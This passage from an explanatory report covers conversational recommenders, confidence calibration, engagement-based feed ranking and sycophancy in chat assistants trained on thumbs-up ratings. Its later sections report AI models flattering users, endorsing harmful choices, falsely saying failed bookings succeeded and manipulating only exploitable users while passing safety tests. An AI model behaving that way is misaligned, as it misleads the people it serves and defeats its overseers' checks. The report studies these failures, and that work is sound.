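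The service can also ask a clarifying question. Suppose the film is three hours long and there is an even chance that the viewer has that much time. If she does, confidence in the film doubles to 60% and naming it is worth 5.2. If she doesn't, the service can still name the genre for 2.8. The average is 4, which is 1.2 more than naming the genre without asking, so the question is worth asking if the loss of her time and patience is less than 1.2.

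Questions can also establish what a word means to someone. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) uses them to learn how a person's preferences shape the meaning of subjective descriptions of items. A "light" film, for example, might be a comedy to one viewer and anything under 90 minutes to another.

A hedge such as "you might like this film" is less helpful, because it does not show whether the doubt is about the film or the genre. Ellinger and Groh criticize putting "probably" before an exact date for the same reason. "You seem to want a heist film, and this one is a guess" is clearer, and it lets the viewer reject the film without appearing to reject the genre. Hedging improves the expected value only if it reduces the loss from a wrong suggestion. In the example, it would have to reduce the loss from a wrong film from 2 to below about 0.3 for the film to be a better suggestion than the genre.

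### Rules for when to ask and when to recommend

Designers of conversational recommenders have to decide when the system should stop asking questions. Gao, Lei and colleagues (2021) say in *Advances and Challenges in Conversational Recommender Systems* that a system should recommend only when its confidence is high, but should get there in as few turns as possible because users lose patience. The Adaptive Place Advisor asked about cuisine, price and so on until three or fewer suitable restaurants remained, then suggested them one at a time.

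A later system called MINICORN bases the decision on uncertainty about the user's tastes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimalist and High-performance Conversational Recommendation with Uncertainty Estimation for User Preference*, give every attribute, such as "jazz", a number q between 0 and 1 for how likely the user is to want it. The system's confidence about that attribute is the distance from the midpoint:

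C = |q − 0.5|

MINICORN asks a question if it has turns left, more than ten items still fit, and C is at or below a threshold, α, for at least one attribute. Otherwise it recommends ten items. With α at 0.1, the condition on C is met as long as any q is between 0.4 and 0.6. MINICORN asks about the attribute it is least sure of, based on both how close q is to 0.5 and how much q changes when it randomly switches off parts of its network.

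The researchers tested MINICORN on simulated users, each looking for one item. The table shows how many found it within 15 turns:

| System | Music | Films | Local businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends at every turn | 22% | 33% | 24% |
| Best rival, which learned when to ask | 47% | 74% | 49% |
| MINICORN | 78% | 80% | 52% |

With α at 0, MINICORN recommended throughout the conversation. It did relatively well for the first six turns and then fell behind. The best threshold therefore depends on how long users will keep talking. Fifteen turns is a long conversation for choosing a song. The simulated users also never changed their minds or gave a wrong answer.

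Asking about the most uncertain attribute worked better than asking about the one whose answer would change the recommended list most. This seems to conflict with the EachMovie experiment, in which asking about the most unpredictable films barely helped. The results may differ because changing a list doesn't always improve it, and because MINICORN could ask several questions in a row, so an answer with no immediate use might become useful later.

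A more recent system, described in *Research on Conversational Recommender System Considering Consumer Types* (Luo, Fang and Sun, 2026), also considers how many items still fit what the user has said. The paper is an unfinished draft and gives the rule inconsistently. In the text, the system recommends once fewer than 50 items remain, but in the algorithm it does so automatically only at ten or fewer. Between 11 and 50, the algorithm compares how asking and recommending would change the ranking of the item the user wants. A live service could not make this comparison directly, because that item is known only in a simulation.

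The number of remaining items is also a poor measure of confidence. Ten films might each have a 10% chance of being the right one, or one might have a 91% chance and the others 1% each. In the first case the service should ask a question or show several films, and in the second it should name the likely film. Luo, Fang and Sun's idea of adjusting the length of the conversation to the person is more promising. Their system allows up to 15 turns for people who compare many options and know little about the product, and up to 12 for knowledgeable people who are happy with something good enough.

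### How language-model assistants handle uncertainty

Language models rarely ask clarifying questions unless prompted. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognised ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, yet typically answered them more than 95% of the time and asked for clarification in at most about 5% of cases.

Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether assistants adapt to how reliable their knowledge of a user's tastes is. In one example, a user says she prefers savoury food but later mentions exploring local bakeries, so her old preference may no longer hold. The researchers showed people 500 conversations and asked which reply they preferred. People chose a reply that acted on the user's preference 90% of the time when it was settled, but only 9% of the time when it was uncertain. In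 the uncertain cases, most of the other choices were split almost evenly between asking an open question, checking whether the old preference still held, and offering options without committing to one.

Eight models then wrote their own replies. When the preference was settled, 83% of the replies took an approach that people found acceptable, but when it was uncertain, only 37% did. GPT-5.4 did best in the uncertain cases, at 62%. The usual mistake in these cases was to act on the old preference. The models were more reliable at recognising a suitable reply than at writing one. When they had to choose between ready-made replies to uncertain cases, they picked an acceptable one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

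Prompting the models to be more careful mostly made them hedge even when the preference was settled. Training worked better. Dey and colleagues rewarded four smaller models for choosing between approaches in roughly the proportions that people preferred. Acceptable replies rose from 48% to about 66%, compared with 56% after more conventional training. Language models played invented users in the conversations, and the judges were onlookers, so these results do not show which replies would help a real person.

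Asking too many questions is also a failure, as Cursor found when Composer learned to ask unnecessary ones. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that gives an assistant 1 point for working out what a simulated user means, then subtracts points for the length of its messages and for unhelpful questions. One model, K2-Think V2, was right 74% of the time but scored −4.2 because its conversations were so long. GPT-4.1 asked about one question per conversation, was right 79% of the time, and scored 0.66.

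The same test includes 377 product searches in which several products fit the request. The researchers scored three models on these searches, using a scale where 0 means matching a strong reference strategy and 1 means doing no better than an immediate guess. The models scored 0.99, 1.07 and 2.01, so even the best gained almost nothing overall by asking questions.

On the test's factual questions, Qwen 3.5 Flash also did worse when the simulated user gave contradictory answers. It took 2.3 turns on average instead of 1.1, and its success rate fell from 71% to 67%. Someone who is unsure what they feel like watching may well give contradictory answers too.

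### Why acceptance rewards vagueness

A service that counts every accepted suggestion as a success has an incentive to make vague suggestions. With Cursor's simplified rewards of 0.75 for an acceptance and −0.25 for a refusal, the genre in the example earns 0.55 on average and the film 0.05. Even if confidence in the film rose to 70%, the genre would still earn more, although naming the film would then be worth 6.4 to the viewer and naming the genre only 2.8. The film can never earn more than the genre under this reward if everyone who wants the film also wants the genre. Code completion has a similar problem with short fragments.

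Ellinger and Groh found that when they compared answers mainly on correctness, a generic reply such as "an author" beat all four models more often than it lost, both before and after training. Their main scoring system avoids this by giving more credit to answers that narrow down the possibilities. A recommender could similarly give more reward for an accepted film than for an accepted genre.

A user's agreement to a suggested genre is also weak evidence that the suggestion helped. A viewer might agree to a heist film, search for 20 minutes and go to bed without watching anything. Advice such as "Get more sleep" has the same weakness, because it is easy to agree with and leaves the difficult part to the user. (The UK trial of AI advice, described later, covers the difference between general and actionable advice.) To learn whether a broad suggestion was useful, the service would have to find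 out what the person did next.

### When confidence is wrong

The 40% threshold is only useful if 40% confidence means being right about 40% of the time. This match between confidence and accuracy is called calibration. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models became more overconfident as the margin of error allowed in their answers narrowed. If the same is true of recommendations, systems will tend to be too specific. Suppose the service gives the film a 45% chance of being right when the true chance is 30%, and its 80% estimate for the genre is accurate. It will name the film and lose 1.2 in expected value.

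Language-model recommenders also seem to adjust their confidence too little. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with the share of their suggestions that were in the catalogue. Average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100, while the share in the catalogue ranged from 39% to 99%. Confidence depended more on the model than on the catalogue. This is a minimal test, since a film can be in the catalogue and still be wrong for the viewer.

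Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct if a system is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that the confidence scores of AI agents were consistently too high but still useful for ranking. Engineers can then look up how often the system was right at each level of stated confidence and use that figure instead.

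This correction does not help much if confidence is nearly the same for right and wrong answers. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026), a language model correctly predicted users' next "likes" 54% of the time, compared with 59% for a simple method based on each user's past behaviour. The model's average confidence was 75% when it was right and 72% when it was wrong. Lowering all its confidence scores would bring them closer to its actual accuracy, but it would still be hard to tell which predictions to trust.

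Even a service that is well calibrated on average can be wrong about individuals. Suppose it is 30% confident in a film for every viewer, but the true probability is 50% for half of them and 10% for the rest. It will name the genre for everyone, which gives an average value of 2.8. If it could tell the two groups apart, it would name the film for the first group and raise the average to 3.4.

Such differences take many responses from one person to detect. If a viewer's true acceptance rate is 30%, she will accept between one and five of her first ten suggestions 92% of the time. A viewer whose true rate is 50% will do so 62% of the time. The service could learn faster by combining each viewer's responses with those of similar people, but its confidence would then depend on how similar those people are to the viewer.

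## What users choose and what they say they want on social media

A recommender can predict a person's choices with perfect calibration and still show her things she says she does not want. Social media is a good place to look for this gap because platforms rank posts mainly by how they expect users to react. About 42 million people use X, formerly Twitter, each day. Together they write roughly 400 million posts, but each person reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The aim of keeping people entertained is too general to determine which post to show next, so the company needs a score it can calculate for every post. In April 2023, Twitter's score combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and spending at least two minutes on a tweet.

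### An audit of Twitter's ranking

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the tweets that this ranking picked with tweets in date order. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their personalised feed and covered the screen so that they could not read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged what emotions the author expressed, reported what they felt, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. For political tweets, they also reported any hostility the author expressed towards a political out-group (the side the author opposes) and how the tweet made them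 feel about each side.

The chronological feed allows for the fact that people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in both feeds, so only the extra anger in the personalised feed is due to the algorithm. The table gives the differences between the feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings varied within the chronological feed:

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
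|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to an out-group | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader wanted tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a random tweet from the personalised feed was angrier than a random one from the chronological feed about 63% of the time. On the same assumption, readers would prefer the personalised tweet 52% of the time overall, but 45% when both tweets were political.

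Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the personalised feed. Readers also said they slightly preferred that feed's tweets overall, but they preferred the political tweets in the other feed. The personalised feed made readers angrier and slightly happier.

Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they had to read every tweet instead of scrolling past some. The drop in readers' opinion of the other side may also be brief. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on hostility between parties over two weeks to three months.

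### A feed ranked by stated preference

The researchers then used the same ratings to build a third feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the reader wanted tweets like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not want them. They kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly 20 tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets than the personalised feed.

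Nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and the feed contained fewer tweets from people on that side. Someone who asks for a more pleasant feed may therefore get a more one-sided one. Readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly from those after reading the personalised feed.

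When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to an out-group, hostile content fell sharply and readers did not see more from their own side. Tie-breaking had this effect because many tweets tie on a three-point scale, but the researchers chose to favour civility without users having asked for it.

This feed was hypothetical, so no participant ever used it. Twitter had picked half of the available tweets for engagement, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. Each participant also supplied both sets of ratings, and someone who disliked a tweet may have been more likely to call its author angry. This possible bias is less of a concern for the ratings of authors' emotions, because the language model GPT-4 gave broadly similar results when it labelled the tweets' content, but GPT-4 could not check what readers felt.

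### Which reactions match people's values

A newer study of X suggests a possible source of the mismatch. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users in autumn 2024 how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition, security and caring for others. A language model identified the values expressed in posts from accounts those users followed. The researchers then calculated rank correlations, which are 1 when two lists have the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

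People's own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from the accounts they followed. The correlation with the values that X's ranking promoted was −0.15. How well people's reactions matched their values depended on the kind of reaction:

| Correlation with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
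| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In a repeat of the study, the correlation with the promoted values was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to argue. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a user who argues with posts she objects to may get more of them, and then argue with those too. The researchers have not tested this explanation experimentally. Their evidence on replies is also limited, since only about 65 (6.8%) of the 961 reactions they recorded from 149 people were replies.

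### Why longer sessions can be worth less

The two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which an impulsive self sometimes keeps a user scrolling, shows how a company could mistake a worse feed for a better one. After each item, there is a probability q that the user's reflective self still wants more. While she does, each item is worth v to her on average. Whatever she would do instead is worth W per item's worth of time. As before, p is the probability that an item hooks her impulsive self. Her average session, in items, is

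T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and its average value to her reflective self, after subtracting what she gives up, is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items she wants. The second covers the items she scrolls through after she has had enough, which give her nothing and each subtract W. If S would be below 0, she does not open the app.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so that she wants five items on average and gains 2 from each. Making the content more "moreish", which is the paper's word for a high p, has the following effect:

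| p | Items per session | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 10 |
| 50% | 6 | 9 |
| 80% | 9 | 6 |
| 90% | 14 | 1 |
| 95% | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A company that raised p in small steps would see sessions grow longer until the user suddenly quit. Sessions are longest at a p of about 91%, where the value to her reaches 0. The company could not predict this from session length alone, because she might also view nine items because she wants to see that many. With p at 0 and everything else the same, a nine-item session would be worth 18 to her instead of 6.

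Engagement can also mislead when a user has no impulsive self. If v falls to 1.5 and q rises to 0.9, she wants ten items instead of five, but the session is worth only 5. An example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the most engaging content is not the most valuable, it is either more moreish, or less valuable per item and slower to satisfy. When nothing on a platform is very moreish and all items are about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising value.

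A survey can help a company work out which situation it is in. If users say they wanted to see five items but they saw nine, the four extra items imply that p is 80%. However, the company should not simply minimise unwanted use, because someone who never opens the app also has no unwanted use, and the reflective self sometimes enjoys moreish content more too.

The model assumes that the mix of content stays fixed while people respond to it. It implies, for example, that adding breaks to a very moreish feed could greatly shorten sessions. The sleep reminders on the Chinese video platform had the opposite effect, apparently because its recommender learned from how people responded to them. The Twitter audit fits the model loosely, because the ranking increased use while picking political tweets that people wanted less. But the audit did not measure p, and a person can have a considered reason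 to reply to a tweet she would rather not have seen, such as to correct a false claim.

### Temptation and what people would do instead

Kleinberg and colleagues study how long people stay on a platform, while *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) models what they choose. Every option has an enrichment value, which is what the user really wants to maximise, and a temptation value, which affects her choice but does her no good. She picks the option with the highest weighted average of the two, and her options include anything she could do off the platform.

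Suppose the late-night viewer gives enrichment a weight of 0.25 and temptation a weight of 0.75:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Crime series | 3 | 8 | 6.75 |
| Scrolling on her phone | 1 | 6 | 4.75 |
| Going to bed | 9 | 3 | 4.5 |

In the early evening, she scrolls on her phone if she doesn't watch anything. If the service recommends only the documentary, she scrolls and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends only the science show, she watches it and gets 6. If it recommends both the science show and the crime series, she picks the crime series and gets 3. Adding the crime series therefore halves her enrichment, although an extra recommendation cannot hurt someone who always picks what is best for her.

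At 11.40 pm, her alternative to watching is going to bed. If the service recommends the science show, she stays up to watch it, which is worth 6 to her. Recommending only the documentary is best, because she turns it down and goes to bed, which is worth 9. A service that counts acceptances would record that recommendation as a failure.

Anwar and colleagues prove that, if the platform knows all these values and how likely each alternative is, the best strategy is to recommend whichever item gives the highest expected enrichment in the current round, including the enrichment the user gets from an alternative if she turns the item down. A real platform would have to estimate the values. Their method for doing this compares choices with ratings, assuming that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. It also requires a survey of how worthwhile people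 find what they do off the platform.

In simulations with 1,000 users, this recommender beat ranking by clicks and ranking by ratings. Ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings when the alternatives off the platform were worse than the content on it, because tempting recommendations kept people away from those alternatives. The researchers also used real film ratings from the MovieLens website, but they had to simulate the choices and assume that temptation did not affect the ratings. The results therefore show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes. Anwar and colleagues consider the model a better fit for YouTube and Netflix than for X, where seeing a post is almost the same as consuming it.

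### Whether people can pick the better algorithm

Anwar and colleagues propose a recommender and suggest letting users choose between it and one that maximises engagement. They expect the user's reflective self to choose the proposed recommender, which requires people to recognise which algorithm serves them better. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested whether people can do this in an experiment where, unlike on a real platform, the researcher knew each algorithm's exact objective.

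The 284 American participants chose between lotteries with prizes of $0, $5 and $10. Each first stated the smallest certain payment she would accept in place of an even chance of $10 or nothing. Schleef used this answer to estimate her attitude to risk, and from that how much she would value any lottery. In each round, an algorithm picked ten of 20 lotteries and ranked them. One ranked them by their value to the participant. The other, the "platform" algorithm, favoured lotteries she would value highly but that were cheap to pay out. Participants used each algorithm for ten rounds, knowing them only as Algorithm 1 and Algorithm 2.

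People adjusted to the algorithm they had, taking the top lottery 45% of the time when the algorithm served them and 21% of the time when it served the platform. They still did worse with the platform's algorithm, losing an estimated $0.70 per round in expected winnings and $0.57 in what the lottery was worth to them, out of about $6. These estimates are for people who were close to neutral about risk, and people with strong feelings about risk mostly lost less. A company that inferred people's tastes from these choices without allowing for the ranking would get them wrong, because the same people chose differently when the algorithm changed.

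Before the last ten rounds, each participant received $1 and had a 50–50 chance of getting either algorithm. They could spend the money to change those odds, at 2 cents per percentage point. On average, they spent 14 cents to improve their odds of getting the algorithm that served them. Their spending was almost unrelated to how much they had gained from it. Gains, time saved and the order of the algorithms together explained about 3% of the variation in spending. Schleef concludes that offering a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers.

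The price weakens this conclusion. By Schleef's calculation, the extra winnings from the better algorithm were never worth 2 cents per percentage point, whatever a person's attitude to risk. People who judged the algorithms perfectly should therefore have spent nothing, so their spending would not have tracked their gains. The result does show that many people paid for something that was not worth the money. A lower price would better test whether people can tell how much an algorithm helps them.

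### How platforms use surveys

Companies use feedback from users as well as data on their behaviour. Some ask about single posts, with questions such as "How interested are you in this post?", or provide a "show less" button. Others ask about a whole session or day. For example, in 2023 YouTube asked people whether their homepage had shown them too many clickbait videos or too many spoilers. Few users answer, so companies train models to predict how each user would answer about each post, and use these predictions to rank posts, alongside predicted clicks and replies.

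In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected what companies have learned about these signals, drawing on a workshop with 18 experts from seven platforms. Several platforms reported that at least one of their models of survey answers correlated with long-term retention (people continuing to return). Other surveys showed no such link, and the result depended on the survey's wording and how the company defined retention. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on the question.

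It is sensible for a company to care about retention, but retention is a form of engagement. If a company keeps only the survey questions that predict retention, it will drop any question whose answers would lead it to show people less and let them leave sooner. In the two-selves example, cutting p from 80% to 0 would shorten sessions from nine items to five while raising their value from 6 to 10.

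Kleinberg and colleagues propose using surveys as a check on engagement rather than as a target for the ranking. A few thousand answers are too few to rank millions of posts, but they may be enough to show whether changes that lengthen sessions also make people more satisfied. If those changes don't, the company should rely less on its behavioural data.

Platforms earn money from advertising, which gives them a reason to resist anything that reduces use, but this may conflict less than it seems with giving users what they say they want. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues that moved hostile political posts lower in people's feeds on X and found no drop in how much those people liked and shared posts.

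### The case for trusting choices

Economists have usually trusted choices more than survey answers. People can say they want more documentaries without giving up an evening to watch one. A question about "tweets like this one" is hypothetical, and people may give the answer they think the researcher wants or the one that flatters them. The few who answer may also be unrepresentative. On this view, Milli and colleagues' survey showed that people like to think of themselves as above political quarrels, and Twitter's engagement data gave a more accurate picture of what they wanted.

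The same behaviour often fits both interpretations. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, a 2009 study of an online DVD service that Anwar and colleagues cite, found that the films customers put on their rental lists were not the ones they were quickest to watch. The lists may have given a flattering picture of customers' tastes, or the customers may have really wanted to see the highbrow films and given in to easier ones. One of Anwar's team ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, and returned it unwatched after four months, but later watched it on a 15-hour flight. The wish to see it was apparently real, but the team member acted on it only when there was little else to do.

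Self-flattering answers are not a good explanation for all of the Twitter audit's results. Participants who wanted to look fair-minded would have rejected attacks on the other side, but such attacks stayed about as common in the feed built from their answers. The explanation is more plausible for a Facebook study that Milli and colleagues discuss, because few people would tell a researcher that they want to see less of other races. In that study, ranking by engagement showed people more from their own race or religion, and ranking by stated preference showed them less.

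Users' choices are also a flawed measure of their wellbeing. Kleinberg and colleagues report that when experimenters persuaded people to stop using social media, they did not seem less happy, and some seemed happier. If people had been using it only as much as was good for them, stopping should have made them worse off. This is evidence against treating time spent as a benefit, but it does not show that a feed based on surveys would make people happier.

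A platform that distrusts surveys can still use its behavioural data more carefully. In the study by Epstein and colleagues, the accounts people followed and the posts they shared matched their stated values fairly well, but their replies did not. Following an account takes more deliberation than replying to a post, so a platform could give more weight to follows and reposts and less to replies. However, the ranking also influences follows, because people tend to follow accounts that the feed has already shown them.

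## Thumbs-up ratings as a training signal in ChatGPT

Clicking thumbs-up is more deliberate than replying to a post in anger, so it should be better evidence of what someone values. In April 2025, OpenAI used these ratings to help train a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Four days after it began releasing the update, OpenAI started withdrawing it because the model had become too flattering and agreeable.

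### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), describes the training and the decision to launch. It also says that the model had not only flattered people but validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

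OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's memory of users and included more recent data.

OpenAI states that it added the signal, but it is more tentative about what went wrong. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believed the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that ratings can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI did not say what the primary signal measured or publish a separate test of each change, so the episode does not show that ratings alone caused the problem.

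Some invented numbers show how changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose a user asks whether to quit her job tomorrow without a plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. Training favours the answer with the higher weighted average:

| Weight on approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
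| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The flattering answer scores higher than the frank one once approval has more than about 43% of the weight. A single change that moved 25% of the weight to approval would leave the frank answer ahead, but two such changes together would put the flattering answer ahead.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and launched the model, which it later said was the wrong decision.

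The A/B tests were a poor check on this change. They compared thumbs ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how much people used the model. A model that has learned to earn approval should do well on the first two measures even if its advice has become worse. There is good reason to take the testers' unease seriously, because they were judging something other than approval.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

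In its first account, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction and to let people choose between several default personalities. In its second, it promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let problems of personality or honesty block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to describe known limitations when it announced an update. OpenAI did not promise in either account to stop training on thumbs ratings.

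### Why early ratings reward good news

A user can rate advice about quitting her job within a minute of reading it, but she may not know for months whether the advice was good. Her rating therefore depends on what she expects to happen, which the advice has just influenced. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) uses the term "foresight value" for the utility a user expects from an interaction, given what she believes after talking to the AI.

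An answer can raise this value by helping the user make a better decision or by making her more optimistic about the decision she was already going to make. Both kinds of answer get the same rating, so training makes both more common. Rewarding accepted code has a similar weakness, but a program sometimes fails while the programmer is still looking at it.

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) warned in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on user feedback could make models manipulative and deceptive. They trained language models on ratings from simulated users who asked for advice, support or help with bookings. The models learned to encourage harmful choices, agree with extreme opinions and say that failed bookings had succeeded. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement,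 a model learned to recognise those users, encourage their harmful choices and behave normally with everyone else.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed these changes, much as OpenAI's offline evaluations later did. Adding safety data to the training improved the models' scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Because the researchers decided how the simulated users would give ratings, the study shows what training on flawed ratings can do, but not how common such ratings are among real people.

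### How people rate advice that takes their side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues began by measuring how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human answers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' average was 48% higher, apparently meaning percentage points. These rates exclude answers that took no explicit side, which were most of a typical model's answers.

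The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where other users had judged that the poster was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. In one case described by The Decoder, somebody had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

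Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of such answers. In two of them, participants imagined being the author of one of four Reddit posts and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a supportive or critical chatbot. The table shows the estimated effect of getting the supportive version, in points on a seven-point scale:

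| Participants' rating | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I should apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The response was good | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| I would come back with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Training a model on these quality ratings would reward the answers that made people less willing to apologise. Telling people that they were talking to an AI would probably not solve this. In the second experiment, people rated a reply lower when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply affected their view of the conflict just as much.

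The comparison exaggerates how much people like flattery, because the alternative was a harsh chatbot. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some participants may have rated it lower for being unfair. In the third experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some people may have been right not to apologise.

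In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. The neutral chatbot gave several perspectives without taking a side. Participants assigned a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal dilemmas. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user's plan was questionable.

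People consistently found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after talking to it. But compared with the neutral group, they reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7) and no difference in emotional wellbeing. Three weeks of experience did not correct the chatbot's higher ratings, but people rated each conversation just after it ended and never went back to rate earlier advice after seeing how it had turned out.

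Some of the harms also look smaller when the sycophantic chatbot is compared with a neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than discussing it with the neutral one. Part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves.

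In their last study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three chatbots without labels and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of them. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. This is a problem for OpenAI's plan to let users choose a personality, since many people would choose a sycophantic one.

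Approval ratings may also discourage a company from fixing a sycophantic model. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people used five-point scales to rate an objective version of an assistant and the ordinary version, which was already quite sycophantic. They rated the objective version 0.78 points lower for respect and 0.52 points lower for trust. The objective version would probably have lost an A/B test that measured approval.

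### How users rated potentially disempowering conversations

Evidence from real use comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had Claude classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They were looking for "potentially disempowering" conversations, which might give the user false beliefs, replace her value judgements with the AI's, or lead her to act against her own values. For example, the AI might tell a user, after hearing only her side, that her partner is "toxic" and that she must leave.

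In its summary of the study, Anthropic puts severe cases at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each type. Users usually asked for this kind of help, with questions such as "what should I do?", and seldom objected to the answers.

To find out how people felt about these conversations, the researchers classified more than 500,000 others that users had rated. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. But the share was below average when there were signs that a user had adopted the AI's value judgement or acted on its advice. Some people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have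 trusted their intuition.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that approval falls once people see the consequences. The classifier often recognised such cases because the user expressed regret, and people who express regret will naturally give fewer thumbs-ups. Users who had acted on the advice and were happy with it may have had no reason to mention it. Few people rate conversations, and those who do may be unusual.

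Users who showed signs of having adopted a false belief were the exception, because they still gave more thumbs-ups than average. This limits what a company can learn by asking people again later, since someone who now believes her colleagues are spying on her will probably still approve of the answer that confirmed it.

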